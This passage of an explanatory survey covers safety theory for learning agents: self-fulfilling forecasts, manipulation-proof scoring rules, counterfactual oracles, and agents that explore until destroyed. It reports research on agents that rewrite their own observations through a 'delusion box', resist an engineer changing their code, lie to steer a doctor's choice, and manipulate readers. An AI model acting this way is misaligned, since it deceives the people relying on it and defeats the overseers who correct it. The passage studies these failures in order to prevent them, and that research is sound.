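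The paper's example is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The same mathematics applies to a lender forecasting defaults. Suppose 70 per cent of a group of borrowers would default if the lender forecast 50 per cent. A higher forecast leads to a higher interest rate, so each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the default rate by 0.2 percentage points.

| | Forecast | Default rate that follows | Average squared error |
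|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal forecast overstates the risk by almost 7 percentage points, and this pushes more borrowers into default. Its error is still lower, because an outcome with a 76.7 per cent chance is slightly easier to predict than one with a 75 per cent chance.

Hibbard's learner would not favour the 83.3 per cent forecast for this reason. It fits each model to data that already exist, so if it settles on a forecast at all, it should settle on a stable one. This is an advantage of scoring models only on past data.

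Whether retraining settles depends on how strongly the forecasts affect the world. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

where ε limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit, γ is the least curvature of the loss (the measure of error), and β limits how fast its slope can change. If the model is a forecast of one yes-or-no event and the loss is squared error, γ and β are both 2. The condition then says that the true chance must always move less than the forecast does. The lender meets it easily. Starting from 70 per cent, retraining gives 74, then 74.8, then 74.96, and each step removes four-fifths of the remaining gap.

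The bank does not meet the condition, because moving the forecast from 0.49 to 0.5 raises the true chance from 0.1 to 0.9. Retraining still settles in this case, but on whichever stable forecast is closer to the starting one.

In another case from Perdomo and colleagues, no stable forecast exists. Suppose households save power whenever the grid's operator forecasts at least a 50 per cent chance of a shortage, and this prevents the shortage. When the forecast is lower, they use so much power that a shortage occurs. An operator who retrains on only the latest month will forecast 100 per cent, then 0, then 100 again, and will be wrong every time. The forecast with the lowest error is 50 per cent, even though publishing it guarantees there will be no shortage.

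*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the field's aim as finding algorithms whose models do well on the data those models bring about. That is a sensible aim for a lender, but by the same standard the newspaper that forecasts a run with probability 0.9 does as well as the one whose forecast keeps the bank open.

### Training that rewards influence

A learner that scores each report alone can still come to make forecasts that improve its later scores, if something else selects for them. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied how this might happen. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's data that its own behaviour causes. The researchers say an incentive to cause such a shift is present if the shift would improve the algorithm's results, and hidden if the algorithm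 learns as though the incentive did not exist. They tested whether a routine change to the training method could make an algorithm act on a hidden incentive.

In the simplest test, a program predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and makes the next prediction easier. A program that learns only from its immediate error should not do this, and programs trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never did.

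The researchers then added population-based training, a common method that trains many copies of a program in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each copy still learned only from its immediate error, but with large populations the programs often made the high prediction. Larger populations were more likely to contain a copy that happened to benefit from making that prediction, and selection then spread that copy.

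Another test used a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating, but lowers the next reward by a full point. The designers set the agent to count only the current reward, so they wanted it to defect. Population-based training again produced agents that cooperated with their future selves.

Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed the same test in three of five runs without any selection between copies. In those runs, the agent cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so its record linked cooperating now with the benefits of having cooperated a moment earlier. This suggests that setting a learner to ignore the future isn't enough to rule out long-term influence.

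Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that predicts which kind of article each reader will click. Showing people a topic increased their interest in it, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Over 20 trials, population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of reader after a few hundred steps. The training method affected the size of these changes even though the measure of success stayed the same. The simulation was built to allow such changes, so it gives little indication of how large they would be in a real news service.

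To remedy this, the researchers moved the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited whichever learner came next. Behaviour in both tests became close to normal, although with ten learners and very frequent selection the agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. The remedy did not work well in the news simulation.

Hibbard's exact search has no population and no outer round of selection. A real learner would probably go through such a round, because engineers compare versions and keep the best. Suppose the true chance of a bank run during a panic is 0.95 instead of 0.9. One version of the learner has settled on a forecast of 0.1 in one town, and another has settled on 0.95 in the next. Their average squared errors are 0.09 and 0.0475, so an engineer who selects for accuracy will keep the second version, whose forecasts ruin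 banks.

This can happen without any version planning it. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) names economic competition as another process that could select for influential forecasts. Firms might also seek influence deliberately. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on performative prediction, describes how firms with enough "performative power" can use their models to steer people towards more profitable outcomes.

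### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

One remedy is to make sure that a forecast can't affect the outcome used to score it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose this for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. As a worst case, they assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and will manipulate its readers if that raises its reward.

Their counterfactual oracle works like this:

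1. The oracle produces an answer, and a random process decides whether anyone may read it.
2. Usually people may read it. The system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then shows them the answer.
3. Occasionally nobody may read it. An automatic system stores the answer, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. Its best answer is the outcome expected if the answer stays hidden. If depositors stay calm when no forecast appears, the oracle will put the chance of a bank run at 0.1, and the newspaper can safely print that forecast.

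The published answer can still be wrong, because publication may change the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a forecast changed the company's profit to the sum of 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been and 60 per cent of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 without a published forecast, the network learns to forecast 6, but publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8. A published forecast of 10.5 would have been correct. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

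This is less of a drawback when people want a warning. An operator who asks about a power shortage mostly wants to know what will happen if nobody acts, and would be happy if the published forecast turned out to be wrong.

The hidden answers are a bigger drawback. If the system hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle gets feedback on only that one, and one warning in a hundred about a failing substation goes unread. The operator also can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then base its answer on what people would do after reading the second's. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that a machine must be able to check the outcome, and that the checking system must resist tampering. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, for instance, someone has to test the treatment even when nobody has seen the forecast.

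They also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which picks its answer from a short list of safe ones. This limits how much it can manipulate its readers, but people still read its answers before it receives a reward. For the bank, a single word could start a run, so the list would have to exclude the answer depositors want to know about.

### Scoring forecasts that people act on

If people will read every forecast, designers can try to find a better scoring rule. A rule is strictly proper if reporting the true probabilities earns a higher expected score than any other report. Squared error has this property, but only when the forecast can't affect the outcome.

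Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule sometimes rewards an inaccurate forecast over the only accurate one. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. In their version of the bank example, the chance of a run rises smoothly with the forecast:

true chance = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

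This gives three accurate forecasts, but none of them has the lowest squared error:

| Forecast | True chance after publication | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A forecaster that takes its own influence into account and minimises its squared error would announce that a run is certain.

For a yes-or-no event, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to accuracy, but the penalties become very uneven. If the true chance can move as far as the forecast does, and the designer wants errors of at most one percentage point, their rule penalises a small mistake near a forecast of 2/3 about 4,000 times as heavily as the same mistake near 1/2. A program trained on such a rule might hardly learn to forecast near 1/2. The forecaster would also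 still score best with either the highest or the lowest of the accurate forecasts, so the rule could favour the bank run. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated worlds with five outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring probabilities and the true ones under the squared-error rule averaged 0.10.

They suggest holding the outcome probabilities fixed while choosing each forecast, then repeating the process. This procedure, which is close to what Hibbard's learner already does, removes the reward for exaggeration, but the starting point still determines which accurate forecast the newspaper prints. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, takes a different approach to yes-or-no forecasts and adds audits, which allow a simple class of scoring rules to discourage manipulation.

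Another approach is to forecast what will happen under each possible response to the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses Covid-19 as an example. People may make a forecast of many cases false by social distancing, or a forecast of few cases false by relaxing. But a forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it can be correct whatever people decide. This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response it is conditioned on. Hibbard's learner reports a program that takes actions as inputs, so it could give conditional forecasts if the history records the responses.

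Conditional forecasts create a new way to cheat. Boeken and colleagues illustrate this with an example adapted from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. One treatment works half the time and another works a quarter of the time, and a doctor will use whichever has the better forecast. An honest forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.25. If the forecaster instead claims that the better treatment works only 20 per cent of the time, the doctor chooses the worse one, whose results are easier to predict, so the error falls to about 0.19 and the false forecast is never tested.

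Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule can prevent such problems in general. They offer two ways out:

- The doctor can pay the forecaster according to how well the patient does. The forecaster then has every reason to recommend the better treatment. But the doctor needs a formula for how good each outcome is, and for an AI that affects everyone, this would be the utility function that Hibbard's learner was supposed to help people find.
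- The doctor can subtract an estimate of how unpredictable the results were. The lie then gains the forecaster nothing, although it doesn't cost anything either. The estimate needs at least two results for each treatment used under the same forecast.

Hudson avoids the need for such a formula by using two or more forecasters. Each one's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. A forecaster no longer gains by steering the doctor towards a predictable treatment, because doing so helps every forecaster equally. In the example, suppose one forecaster lies about the better treatment, the other is honest, and the doctor believes the more hopeful forecast. The doctor then uses the better treatment, and the liar's expected squared error is 0.34, compared with 0.25 for the honest forecaster.

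Hudson proves that with this scoring, and a suitable way of combining the forecasts, the decision-maker takes the best action in every equilibrium (a situation in which no forecaster can gain by changing only its own forecasts). He also tested the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, in which he deliberately rewarded models for influencing the decision. With ordinary scoring, the models became more accurate about the chosen actions but less accurate overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competitive scoring, both overall accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving. The method also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned to manipulate the decision.

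The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, which is a large assumption for forecasters that learn from the same history. Hudson lists relaxing it as future work. Two copies of a learner could share the mistaken belief that the untried lever on the control panel is safe and useful. The operator would then pull the lever and cause a blackout, but both copies would still score zero because their forecasts matched.

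## What goes wrong when the agent must act in order to learn?

Pulling the untried lever once would show what it does. Without surrogates, the learner would have to pull it itself and would need some way to choose which experiments to run. If it compares experiments by predicting their results, Hibbard's proof no longer applies to it.

The learner also needs a goal that ranks some experiments above others. Its designers could reward it for learning, but some measures of learning give an agent a reason to stop observing its environment.

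### A box that rewrites observations

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a short program to the box. The box runs the program on whatever the world sends back, and the agent observes the result. At first the program changes nothing, but the agent can replace it with one that produces any observation the agent chooses. The box stands for any way a capable agent could tamper with its inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues its rewards.

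They considered four agents that plan much as AIXI does but have different goals. Each has already explored enough to be fairly sure that the box exists.

The reward-seeking agent sets the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and r the average reward it expects without using it. The agent's expected average reward is at least P if it uses the box, and at most P × r + (1 − P) if it doesn't, because the most it could receive in a world without a box is 1 at every step. The agent will therefore use the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is two-thirds when r is 0.5.

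The goal-seeking agent scores when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the score. If reaching the goal takes five steps and using a box that fakes the observation takes one, trying the box has the higher expected score once the probability that it works exceeds 1/16.

The prediction-seeking agent scores a point for each observation it predicts correctly. It sets the box to produce something predictable, such as an endless row of zeros, and from then on receives no information from the world, even though its goal seems well suited to learning a model. The reward-seeking agent has to fake only the reward, so it can still observe everything else.

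Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to leave the box alone. It tries to rule out as many candidate environments as possible, and it learns nothing about the world behind the box from zeros it programmed the box to show. Ring and Orseau claim only that it won't use the box constantly. They argue this for a version that plans with full knowledge of the true environment, and they expect similar behaviour from a version that has to learn the environment. They present all these results as "statements" backed by "arguments" because not all of them have rigorous proofs.

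The prediction-seeking agent's failure is relevant to Hibbard's design. If a planning agent were given his learner's score as its goal and could choose what went into the history, it would get the highest scores from monotonous data, which it could collect without a delusion box by pointing its camera at a wall.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposes that an agent should calculate its utility from its model of the world. An agent that wants the street lights on then gains nothing from a fake picture of a lit street, because the lights are still off in its model. He adds that this requires an accurate model, so it can't solve the problem for an agent that must still act to learn one.

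### Paying for information

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) introduced the knowledge-seeking agent as one that needs no teacher and explores its world as well as it can. According to *AIXIjs* (2017), part of the appeal is that the agent doesn't depend on an arbitrary reward signal, because knowledge is an objective quantity once designers have fixed the candidate models and the prior.

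The early version of the agent looks for observations that it can't predict. This makes sense in a deterministic world, because every surprise rules out some possible model of that world. But as Leike explains, noise distracts the agent when the world is random.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, therefore defined an agent that maximises information gain, which measures how much an observation changes the probabilities of the candidate models. If the agent takes action a after history h and observes o, the gain in bits is

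gain = Σ_q P(q | hao) × log₂ [P(q | hao) / P(q | h)]

The agent averages the information gain over the observations it expects and plans for the largest total. On average, this gain equals the fall in entropy, which measures the agent's uncertainty about which model is true.

Suppose there are two candidate programs for the control panel in the earlier example. One makes lever c safe and has probability 8/9, and the other makes it cause a blackout and has probability 1/9. The agent can also toss a coin that it knows to be fair.

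| Action | Expected surprise | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pull a or b | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Pull c | 0.50 bits | 0.50 bits |
| Toss the coin | 1 bit | 0 bits |

An agent that seeks surprise will toss the coin forever, while one that seeks information will pull lever c. It gains 0.17 bits if the lever is safe and 3.17 bits if pulling it blacks out the district, because it thought a blackout was much less likely.

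Orseau and colleagues show that their agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, a guarantee that Hutter's theorem for a fixed policy doesn't provide. They also show that it doesn't count noise as information and that it avoids inescapable traps. Their definition works for any countable class of models and any prior. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that, in deterministic computable environments, both kinds of agent eventually do as well as possible by their own measures.

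None of this limits harm to people. The agent avoids traps because it can't learn much inside one. A blackout that kills hospital patients isn't a trap for an agent with its own batteries, because the agent could keep learning, for example by studying how long the repairs take. The objective also assigns the same value to half a bit of information about a lever as to half a bit about a lethal dose of insulin.

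The total amount of information the agent can gain is often limited. If it starts with 20 bits of uncertainty about which model is true, all its experiments together can gain no more than 20 bits on average, so informative experiments must become rarer. But pulling lever c may be one of the early experiments, and the limit on information doesn't limit how much harm that pull can do.

The agent also acquires a motive to protect itself. Ring and Orseau point out that a knowledge-seeking agent must prevent the environment from modifying it in order to keep choosing its actions intelligently. That environment includes an engineer who tries to change the agent's code. Resisting her would be an unintended instrumental action of the kind that Hibbard's proof rules out for a learner that doesn't plan.

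Ring and Orseau nevertheless conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence, because of the agents they compare, it does best at pursuing its intended goal in the real world. Their comparison does not consider the people the agent might experiment on.

### Doing as well as possible in the end

Most agents have a job besides learning, and explore to do it better. A natural requirement is that such an agent eventually perform as well as anything could from its current position. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, under one further assumption, an agent guaranteed to do this in every computable environment will end up destroyed or incapacitated.

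Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy after history h is the discounted average of the rewards expected from then on, so it also lies between 0 and 1. V(h) is the value of the agent's own policy, and V*(h) is the highest value any policy could achieve after the same history.

- An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap V*(h) − V(h) tends to zero with probability 1.
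- It is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the average of that gap over all the steps so far tends to zero with probability 1.

Suppose one lever pays out two-thirds of the time and another one-third. A strongly optimal agent's chance of pulling the worse lever must fall to zero, but a weakly optimal agent may keep pulling it forever, for example at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, as long as these pulls' share of the total falls to zero.

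An agent can satisfy both definitions even after causing a disaster. If it burns out the grid's only transformer and can never receive any reward again, the best achievable value is zero, which the agent achieves, so its behaviour is optimal from then on. Leike and Hutter (2015) had already warned in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent could satisfy the weak definition by walking into traps.

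Several known agents meet one of these definitions. An agent that uses Thompson sampling picks a model at random according to the current probabilities, acts for a while as if that model were true, and then picks again. It is weakly optimal. Another agent, Inq, is more likely to explore when it expects to gain more information. It is strongly optimal if it discounts future rewards geometrically or in a similar way.

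### Why the agent has to try everything

The further assumption is that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning no course of action leads to nearly maximal rewards forever. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as its value doesn't approach 1.

Suppose a strongly optimal agent on the grid receives a reward of about 0.8 per step and never pulls lever c again after the fifth pull. A second environment could behave exactly like the grid until the sixth pull of c, then give a reward of 1 at every step forever. This environment is computable, because a program for it needs only the grid's rules and a counter, so the agent's optimality guarantee must hold there too.

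Before the sixth pull, the agent can't tell the two environments apart, so if it stops after five pulls in one, it also does so in the other. In the imaginary environment it would then earn 0.8 forever, even though one more pull would always give it a reward of 1. The gap of 0.2 would never close, which contradicts the guarantee. The same argument works for any finite number of pulls, so the agent must pull c infinitely often.

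Cohen and colleagues extend this from single actions to plans in their Try Everything Lemma. If a program can compute the plan, and can recognise a situation that keeps recurring, the agent must carry out the plan from that situation infinitely often.

The agent has to keep looking for heaven even if it thinks heaven is very unlikely. It is designed to eventually perform well in every computable environment, including absurd ones, so it can never stop testing unlikely possibilities. In the paper, one author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and sensibly never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. An asymptotically optimal agent in his position would have to jump to find out whether it could fly.

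### Destroyed or incapacitated

The theorem follows from the lemma in a few lines. Take any event, such as the destruction of the agent. Cohen and colleagues define it as accessible infinitely often if all of the following exist:

- a computable plan that lasts a fixed number of steps;
- a recognisable situation that keeps recurring;
- a fixed probability ε, above zero, such that carrying out the plan from that situation causes the event with at least that probability.

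By the lemma, the agent carries out the plan from that situation infinitely often. Each separate attempt multiplies the chance that the event hasn't happened by at most 1 − ε, so after n attempts that chance is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. If ε is 0.001, the agent has at most a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and at most a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000.

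So with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. The agent's destruction is inaccessible if, after some time, no recognisable, recurring opportunity gives the agent a fixed chance of destroying itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. They argue that in the real world, an agent that loses every means of destroying itself must also lose a great deal of its capacity, since even a pen gives a person the means. They don't call a chess program incapacitated, since it never had any such means.

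The version for weak optimality covers only situations that recur regularly, meaning they make up a positive share of all steps in the long run. An opportunity that comes every thousandth day is regular, but one that comes only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is not. For a weakly optimal agent, every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, so the agent can avoid a dangerous plan if the chances to try it become rare enough.

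The paper's title is about the agent, but the theorem applies to any event, including the death of everyone in the district. For the people who live there, the good outcome is that this event becomes inaccessible. Engineers might, for example, permanently lock the dangerous switch before the agent uses it. The theorem gives no timescale, so they can't use it to work out how long they have, and either outcome could take longer than the machine lasts.

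An agent can count as "incapacitated" while keeping nearly all its powers. Suppose engineers halve the danger after each experiment, from 1 per cent to 0.5, then 0.25 and so on. The danger eventually falls below any fixed ε, so destruction counts as inaccessible, and the agent has about a 98 per cent chance of surviving every experiment. The theorem is therefore less bleak if someone quickly makes the world safer.

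Designers could also make the theorem inapplicable by giving the agent near-maximal rewards forever. An agent that recognised this could stop exploring, but Cohen and colleagues say this would basically mean freezing its policy. They add that all existing asymptotically optimal agents try everything, whether or not such rewards are accessible.

### Worlds where every mistake is reversible

Much of the work in reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming an ergodic environment, as Hutter and Sunehag did for feature maps. Such an environment has no traps that could permanently destroy the agent. Even the worst action only loses it the time it takes to recover, so trying everything is reasonable.

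Assuming that the environment is ergodic makes strong guarantees possible. An agent can then keep its average regret per step falling towards zero, where regret is the reward it has lost compared with following the best policy from the start. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement, since the agent only has to perform well from wherever it has ended up. Cohen and colleagues say it was already well known that agents built for low regret fall into traps if there are any. Their theorem shows that asymptotic optimality is enough to guarantee this.

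An algorithm designed as if every mistake were reversible has no incentive to avoid irreversible ones. Other simplifying assumptions are often useful even when they are false. For example, an algorithm designed for noise with a bell-shaped distribution usually performs only slightly worse with real noise.

A simulator can hide this difference. If engineers train the grid agent in a simulation that restarts every morning, the agent can burn out the main transformer a hundred times and lose less than a day's reward each time. The experiment then appears to do little harm, although the agent could perform it only once on the real grid.

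### An agent that never explores

The destroyed-or-incapacitated theorem doesn't apply to AIXI because AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal. It explores only while it expects a benefit. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent that chooses between two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives either 0 forever or 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on.

The agent gives a probability of 1/2 to the uncertain action never giving rewards and spreads the rest over the steps at which rewards could start, with 1/4 on the first. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the action once at the start is worth about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent explores early. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action never gives rewards rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent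 stops trying and won't find out if the action starts giving rewards at step 200.

Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable for an agent to decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. But the decision depends on the agent's prior, and Leike and Hutter proved that a bad prior can stop AIXI from ever exploring.

They call such a prior dogmatic, and they can build one for any policy that a program can compute, such as "pull lever a every time". They first construct an environment that behaves like AIXI's ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure from it, an outcome they call hell. They then combine this environment with the ordinary mixture in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is a small number they choose, to get the new prior.

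With ε = 0.01, the hell environment has about 99 per cent of the weight. While the agent obeys the policy, both parts give every observation the same probability, so the weights never change, just as no number of pulls of a and b could settle what lever c does. The agent then compares two values:

- Departing from the policy is worth at most 0.0099, because only the ordinary mixture, with 1 per cent of the weight, offers any reward afterwards.
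- Obeying the policy is worth whatever the ordinary mixture predicts for it.

AIXI therefore follows the policy as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.01. It will stick with lever a for a reward of 0.05 even if lever b would give 1. In Leike and Hutter's example, the prior is dogmatic about a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, so AIXI gets a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing at random.

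AIXI's forecasts may still be excellent. It learns to predict the value of the policy it follows, so an observer who checked only those predictions would find nothing wrong.

Leike and Hutter regard these priors as unnatural, but they found no satisfactory rule to exclude them. Requiring that programs translate between the prior's programming language and a standard one with few extra bits would not be enough, because with ε = 0.01 an ordinary program needs at most about 7 extra bits in the dogmatic language. The rule also replaces the problem of choosing a natural prior with that of choosing a standard language.

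A designer might try to use dogma for safety, by making the agent follow a policy that never touches lever c. But she would first need a computable policy that is safe in every situation the agent will meet, and an agent that only follows that policy adds little to it. The agent might also abandon the policy if its expected reward fell below ε, because it would then have almost no reward left to lose.

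An agent can also stop exploring to avoid being destroyed. Ring and Orseau describe an agent whose only aim is to keep its own code intact, in an environment that deletes the code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. They argue that the agent will eventually stop taking that action, so it would never discover if the action later became harmless.

Leike and Hutter name one exception to their result, ergodic Markov decision processes, in which an agent that looks further and further ahead becomes strongly asymptotically optimal whatever its prior. Every mistake in these environments is reversible, so assuming ergodicity hides both the risk that the agent explores until something destroys it and the risk that it is too cautious to explore.

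Leike and Hutter discuss adding an exploration component as a remedy. BayesExp, for example, explores whenever it expects to gain enough information. It is weakly optimal whatever its prior, but it must sometimes take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues then applies to it. An agent could explore more than a dogmatic AIXI and less than BayesExp, for instance by leaving risky experiments to a mentor, but its designers would have to give up the guarantee of weak optimality in every computable environment.

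### Learning returns without a model

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes AIQI, an agent that, unlike all those so far, contains no model of the environment. It predicts only its return, the discounted total of its rewards over a fixed number of future steps. Before each move, it uses a Bayes mixture of return predictors to predict the return for every available action, then takes the action with the highest predicted return. With a small fixed probability τ, it instead picks an action at random.

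Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can come within any chosen margin of strong asymptotic optimality if the mixture includes a predictor that is right about the agent's own returns. This is a demanding condition because those returns depend on how the agent uses the mixture. The theorem also requires τ to be at most a tenth of the margin times (1 − γ), which is 0.001 for a margin of 0.1 and γ = 0.9.

AIQI escapes the dogmatic prior by exploring. One of its return predictors could start with 99 per cent of the weight and predict a return of 0 for every departure from some policy. Even then, on a panel with three levers and τ = 0.001, AIQI pulls each lever with a probability of at least 1/3,000 per step, whatever it predicts. If a departure brings a return to which the dogmatic predictor gave zero probability, that predictor loses all its weight. But if the predictor is right, AIQI's exploration leads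 it into hell, where the return stays at 0. AIQI then counts as optimal there, because no other policy could do better.

AIQI's way of exploring leads to the same conclusion as the theorem of Cohen and colleagues. The theorem itself doesn't apply to AIQI as stated, because AIQI only comes within a margin of optimality. Suppose a recurring situation allows a plan of k actions that destroys the agent with probability ε. AIQI carries out the plan with a probability of at least (τ/3)ᵏ each time, so each opportunity has at least a (τ/3)ᵏ × ε chance of destroying it. Because this lower bound is fixed and above zero, however tiny, the agent is certain to be destroyed eventually if the opportunity keeps recurring. This argument doesn't need the assumption about heaven.

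The wait depends heavily on the length of the plan. The following figures are for an agent that acts once a minute and takes the harmful actions only by chance, assuming the opportunity is always available and the plan always succeeds.

| Harmful actions needed in a row | Approximate average wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 days |
| 2 | 17 years |
| 3 | 51,000 years |

A designer could therefore gain a lot of protection against random exploration by making every dangerous operation require several deliberate steps. AIQI will still take the harmful actions on purpose if it predicts a high return from them.

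AIQI is also a poor replacement for Hibbard's learner. It has no environment model to report, and its predictions of return would leave out the vase in the hall, just as a reward-based feature map does. It also has difficulty learning from surrogates. If the surrogates usually start the reserve generator and then forget to connect it, starting the generator has a low return in their record, even though an agent that then connected it would do well. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail to learn good behaviour from another agent's record in cases where AIXI would succeed.

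The AIQI paper suggests combining AIQI with more sophisticated exploration, such as that of a knowledge-seeking agent. This could make it learn faster, but it would weaken the protection that comes from making an operation require several steps. An agent that expected to learn something from a three-step operation could carry out all three steps on its first day.

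## Can a mentor or built-in caution make learning by acting safe?

An agent is less likely to destroy itself if someone else carries out the dangerous experiments, or if it avoids actions whose effects are still unclear. Researchers have proved theorems about several agents designed on these principles. Each design includes a mentor, a trusted person or policy that can choose actions in the agent's place.

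To compare these approaches, suppose a robot carries parcels across a warehouse floor divided into squares. The shortest route crosses a square, X, that looks like all the others but has rotten boards under it. If the robot steps on X, it falls through and gets no more reward. The mentor is the warehouse manager, who knows about the boards and always goes the long way round.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the long way is worth 0.6, and the shortcut would be worth 0.8 if X were sound. Nobody has ever stepped on X, so two models fit the record equally well. The model in which X is sound is 3 bits shorter, so it has probability 8/9 and the model in which X is fatal has probability 1/9.

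### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues proved that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated, and in the same paper they proposed an agent called Mentee. At each step, Mentee either takes the action with the highest expected reward under its Bayes mixture or lets a mentor choose. It defers more often when it expects to learn more from doing so.

Mentee has one set of hypotheses about the environment and another about how the mentor chooses actions. It uses them to estimate how much information it would gain by letting the mentor act for m steps in a row. Its probability of deferring is

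Σ over m and k of [1 / (m²(m + 1))] × min(1, η × IG(m, k) / m)

where IG(m, k) is the expected gain from m steps of mentoring, as estimated k steps ago. Here k runs from 0 to m − 1, and η is a constant that the designers choose. The weights in front add up to 1, so the result is always a valid probability. Because the sum includes recent estimates, the probability of deferring stays up long enough for the mentor to have a chance of finishing all m steps. This matters if, for example, a machine takes ten steps to start and the first nine reveal nothing.

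Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, Mentee's probability of deferring to the mentor tends to zero and its policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, to within any margin. Mentee defers less over time because, like a knowledge-seeking agent, it can gain only a limited amount of information. Once little remains to be learned, it can predict the results of the mentor's policy accurately, and it has no reason to choose a policy that looks worse.

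The mentor doesn't need to be an expert, but the proof assumes that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among the hypotheses, that both priors have finite entropy, and that the agent's effective planning horizon stays bounded, as it does with a constant discount factor.

In the warehouse, Mentee steps on X because the short cut is worth 8/9 × 0.8, or about 0.71, under the mixture, compared with 0.6 for the long way. Watching the manager doesn't change this, even though she avoids X every time. Mentee keeps its beliefs about the environment independent of its beliefs about the mentor, so it learns that she avoids X without becoming more suspicious of X.

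Both theorems remain true after the agent falls into the hole, because its mentor couldn't earn any reward from the bottom either. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee overall safety. Mentee explores as safely as its mentor acts, but it may generalise badly and destroy itself while doing what it believes is best.

They tested Mentee in a simulated world of 10 × 10 squares with walls, traps and reward dispensers. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each square had a 20 per cent chance of holding a trap. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

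On average over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and more than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, three asymptotically optimal agents that explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7 per cent of steps, give or take 2.5 percentage points. But its probability of deferring fell slowly, and it took a while to return to a dispenser after the mentor led it away.

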